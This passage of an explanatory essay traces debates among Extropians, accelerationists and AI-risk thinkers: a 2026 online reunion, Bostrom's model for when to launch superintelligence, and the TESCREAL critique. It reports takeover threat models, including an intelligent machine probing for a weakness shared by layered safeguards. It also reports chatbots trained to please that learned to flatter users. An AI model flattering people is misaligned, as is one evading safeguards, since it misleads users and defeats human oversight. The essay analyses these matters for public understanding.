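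This works for fraud, because a court can punish the criminal. Yudkowsky fears a machine that does the harm itself and leaves no court to respond, and the manifesto doesn't address that case. It groups people who worry about AI with those who once wanted to stop electricity, cars and vaccines. Metzger's side had also moved a long way since the 1990s, when the Extropians mostly wanted the state to leave them alone. The Alliance now asked the state to use AI in public services and defence, and warned that America was never more than a decade from losing its technological lead.

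The Alliance did not stay influential for long. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* reported past remarks by Chau, its executive director, that Transformer described as racist and sexist. The Alliance's website now lists Chau among its "alumni" and names no successor, though it still lists Metzger and Verdon. By August 2025 a much larger group, Leading the Future, had taken over its role. Fortune (2025) reported that the new group's backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Neither of its two leaders came from the old mailing lists; one had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and the other for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

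Money did not bring quick success. In *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay that does not mention the Alliance, Leicht thought that the accelerationists were "losing ground". They had blocked substantial federal regulation but had failed to stop states from passing laws. Leading the Future's attacks on Alex Bores, a New York politician behind a moderate safety law, had brought him publicity and donations. Leicht, who wants a more moderate pro-AI movement, advised accelerationists to propose their own rules before the public demanded harsher ones.

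### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online for an unmoderated discussion organised by Vita-More's Human+ AI Project. The invitation, *AI and Human Change*, went to an Extropian email group and described the speakers as "longtime friends with different views". Kurzweil opened the event. Peter Voss, who had said at the 2007 Summit that human-level AI was almost certain within ten years, introduced the discussion.

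Nobody neutral seems to have written about the event. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, and the organisers argue against Yudkowsky on their page, above the recording. Stellar Moments gives the fullest account. The reports agree on the main exchanges. The Mindplex writer felt that he was watching the Extropians list of the late 1990s again.

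More began by asking whether Yudkowsky expected disaster only from present methods or from any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would produce much the same problems, and that builders would need "extremely different technology" before a good outcome was even worth considering. He did not think learning to read a machine's internal workings would be enough, and compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is more intelligent than you and still improving.

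Max More found this compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why several AIs with different designs and training would all turn against people, and why a machine would pursue its goal without limit rather than settle for a good enough result. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as a machine with one goal would. As an analogy, he said that Bill Gates wants many things but is not going to give you a billion dollars.

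That addresses the number of goals better than their limits. A machine that stopped at "enough" might leave people plenty of room. But in a world with many AIs, a single one that did not stop would be enough to take that room away, unless the others could restrain it. More's question therefore leads back to whether one machine could outrun the rest, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

Sandberg took a position between them. He thought that messy systems with changeable goals might resemble human brains, and that several imperfect safeguards could together be good enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice seldom line up with those in the next. If each of four safeguards stops nine dangerous actions in ten, and they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But a machine that attempts 10,000 of them has a 63 per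 cent chance of succeeding at least once, and an intelligent machine would look for a weakness that all four safeguards share. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards eventually fail, but hoped that people could add new ones fast enough.

Sandberg also took hope from biology. He said natural selection "totally lost control" of humans, who turned out far richer than selection for reproduction alone would suggest, and that something similar might happen with AI. Yudkowsky answered that nature is also horrifying, and that he did not want to bet on a blind process. The example is less comforting than Sandberg intended, because humanity would be in the position of natural selection, which lost control.

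Max More complained that chatbots had started flattering users by calling every question brilliant, and Sandberg advised telling them not to. This was a minor point in the discussion, but the flattery is a small, harmless example of what Yudkowsky fears, because companies had trained their systems to please people and the systems learned to flatter them.

Yudkowsky proposed that if the United States and China agreed that nobody may build superintelligence, and North Korea built it anyway, the two powers should destroy its data centres with conventional bombs. According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success even if it led to a conventional war, provided that humanity survived. More objected that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce such a ban, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom. Sandberg thought that even dull treaties strongly influence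 how countries behave, but he expected AI to need less and less hardware, which would make it harder to monitor than uranium enrichment. If he is right, More's objection gets stronger over time, because inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres without watching everybody, but couldn't do so if ordinary computers were enough to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was most hopeful about enhancing people. Sandberg suggested copying human brains into software, and Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, watch what happened and proceed carefully. He argued that many humans start out friendly, and that one can check whether a person who has become more intelligent is still friendly. Mindplex reports that he is sceptical of enhancement, but this seems to refer to merging with AI. In 1998 Billy Brown had hoped that people could enhance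 themselves before an AI took over, while Yudkowsky had wanted to build the AI first.

Vita-More was more interested in how people should treat the machines. She argued that a system able to express preferences may deserve moral consideration, whether or not it is conscious, and proposed a "bilateral alignment" in which each side makes concessions. If one side takes every last dime in a deal, she said, others stop trading with it. This is good advice when the parties need each other, but at the 2009 Summit Salamon had given the standard reply, that a superintelligence wanting trading partners could build better ones.

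### The people who die in the meantime

More's main argument was that everybody alive is already dying of ageing, and if advanced AI could prevent this, then blocking it also causes deaths. He had said much the same to Bill Joy in 2000. Yudkowsky could hardly dismiss the argument, because he had cited the daily death toll himself when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. If a superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only the lives of people already born. Yudkowsky thinks that disaster is almost certain, so in his view a delay would cause almost no extra deaths, because the machine would have killed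 the people it was supposed to save. Somebody who expects an extra year of research to reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point should side with More.

Max More also weakened his own case by doubting what current AI could achieve. He said in the debate that language models were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly novel. AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures that year, contradicting the second claim. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More also doubted that current designs would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. But if today's AI won't cure ageing, few people would die because of a pause. More could answer that such AI isn't very dangerous either, so a ban is pointless. But he can't count the full benefit of superintelligence against a pause while doubting that the paused work would produce it.

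Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences." All four would like people to live much longer and to become much more than they are. In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether human survival should matter at all, but nobody at the reunion defended Yudkowsky's old position. Max More's views had changed the least. In 1998 he had expected a "Surge", and he still told Prisco that regulation and culture slow the early spread of new technology.

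### Goertzel, Hanson and Bostrom's timetable

Some former members fit neither camp. Goertzel still wants to build general AI and learn about its ethics along the way. Vita-More's project has announced another discussion with him, More and Voss. The topics include cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while uncertain what they are. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in *Creating Friendly AI*. Hanson still doubts that one AI will suddenly overtake the world. He has argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of descendants with different values, which people would feel about any distant future.

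Bostrom has moved the furthest from what readers of his early work would expect. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that if future people count, a tiny gain in safety justifies millions of years of delay. His 2026 paper counts only people alive now. In it, he rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die fairly soon without it.

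He first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People have about 40 years left on average without it. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everybody immediately, building it gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

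Few people are choosing between launching now and never launching, however, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. In a simplified version of his model, which gives every future year equal weight, the best wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. If research removes 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. If it removes 90 per cent a year, the best time is after 20 months, when the risk is 1 per cent.

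Other assumptions change the result. Valuing distant years less generally favours waiting, but it favours speed if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than young and comfortable ones. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make long delays much more attractive, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely one is.

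Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully: "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest just after the machine exists, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. He would have them test it repeatedly and use the results to decide when to launch it. According to Tallinn, Hassabis had a similar plan, which failed because competitors left no time for a pause. Bostrom also warns that badly managed pauses could do more harm than good.

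The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a constant death rate, so an average of 40 years left to live means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most deaths come late in life. A lower death rate in the early years would justify waiting longer.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk, called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism and found that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. At 58 he is older than most of the people whose lives Bostrom wants to save, but he thinks that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom had limited his conclusion in a preface to the online version, explaining that he had also planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk but had left this for future work that "might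 never get done". Even so, he and Yudkowsky have nearly exchanged places since 1998, when Bostrom wanted to wait and Yudkowsky counted the people who would die during a delay.

### One ideology or several

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call what these people share "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope of spreading minds through the universe, Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism holds that influencing the far future is a moral priority. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their 2024 paper as an answer to why companies want general AI. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building it to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by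 controlling who had children. Jaiswal's 2025 summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds their practical objection that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined.

Torres had argued a year earlier, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that each movement grew out of earlier ones and shared members with them, so the borders between movements are unclear. On this account, "doomers" and accelerationists share more than their apparent opposition may suggest, since both expect advanced technology to bring a magnificent future among the stars and disagree about whether AI will turn on its makers first.

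Much of the record supports Torres's description. More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the same mailing list and spoke at the same Summit, and Tallinn funded both the warnings about AI and the companies building it. Yudkowsky has said that he and More differ over predictions rather than values, which is close to Torres's view. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent general AI, Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to rebuild, because there would then be "a chance of reaching the stars someday."

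*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, adds that fear of an apocalypse has driven these people to develop AI first instead of stopping them from developing it. The history supports this part of the critique best. The Singularity Institute wanted to build the first superintelligence because it feared one built by anyone else, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with some version of that reasoning.

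The link to eugenics is weaker. Torres points to a message on the Extropians list in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent. Bostrom apologised for the message in 2023 and repudiated it, though Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim itself. Torres also notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, but Bostrom added in the same passage that this would happen too slowly to matter. This material is good evidence of what some members believed or tolerated, but it does not show that eugenics led people to build AI. The arguments about takeoff and machine goals do not depend on heredity, and Legg's measure of intelligence does not refer to IQ.

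Torres also relies too much on longtermism to explain the fear, arguing that Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war because trillions of future people outweigh those alive today. Yudkowsky's answer about the stars shows that he does care about the distant future. But anyone who shares his prediction could reach the same policy while caring only about people alive today, since a war with survivors kills fewer of them than a machine that kills everyone. Extinction also remained a question in Bostrom's paper, even though the paper left out future people.

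The journalist Adam Becker makes a related case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), which he discussed later in January 2026 at the Stanford HAI event *Adam Becker & Jon Evans*. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) quotes his name for the shared outlook, "the ideology of technological salvation", and goes further, describing a "cult of AI" whose believers now hold political power. Becker also argues that immortality, space empires and superintelligence are much less plausible than their promoters think. That argument has to be judged on the technical evidence, and the progress of AI since his book came out has made it harder to defend for superintelligence.

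### What an origin can and cannot prove

The most common reply to the critique is that a belief's history does not settle whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things, as people do when they blame moderate Muslims for extremists or atheists for the crimes of godless regimes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the TESCREAL movements did share members, money and ideas. But the main point is right, because whether a machine would pursue the wrong goal after its training does not depend on who first thought of the problem or what else that person believed.

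Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". That includes both More, who thinks a ban on superintelligence would need a tyranny, and Yudkowsky, who would enforce one with bombs. A voter or legislator who knows only that somebody is a TESCREAList can't tell which policy that person wants. The label is more useful to a historian tracing money and friendships. Globaia, a digest of the 2024 paper, notes that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to general AI, and that not everyone associated with them holds every view it describes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the TESCREAL charge among several disputes between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its alignment with human goals, and argues that opinions about AI are too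 varied to divide into two camps.

People's origins matter more when others have to rely on their judgment. Few citizens can check an argument about the goals of a machine that does not exist yet, so they reasonably ask who is making the argument. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes abusive experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy in the community around Yudkowsky, and thinks this history matters now that its former members are asking for the public's trust on AI. The history is a fair reason to want outside checks on them. Their shared background is also a reason to count their opinions carefully, since agreement among ten people who learned to fear AI from the same essays is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached that conclusion separately.

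Some people did reach it separately. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", in which the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, predicted that machines would come to rule over people and recommended destroying them all. Turing expected machines to take control, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned around 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. All three wrote decades before the Extropians. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what AI systems could do. He is a less independent witness than Turing or Wiener, because Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments were well known by then, but he had spent his career outside their circles and could judge the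 systems without their theories.

The optimists had other influences too. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a process that was escaping human control, and welcomed it. Around 2010 Benjamin Noys, a critic of such ideas, named them "accelerationism". The New Atlantis traces the mood behind e/acc mostly to the 2010s, when public opinion turned against technology companies and some of their workers began reading Land, while others read economists who thought that progress had stalled. The name of Verdon's company recalls the Extropians, and Metzger took part in both movements. But most of e/acc's prominent supporters founded or invested in companies, and investors who expect to profit from faster AI have a reason to support it whether or not they have read Max More.
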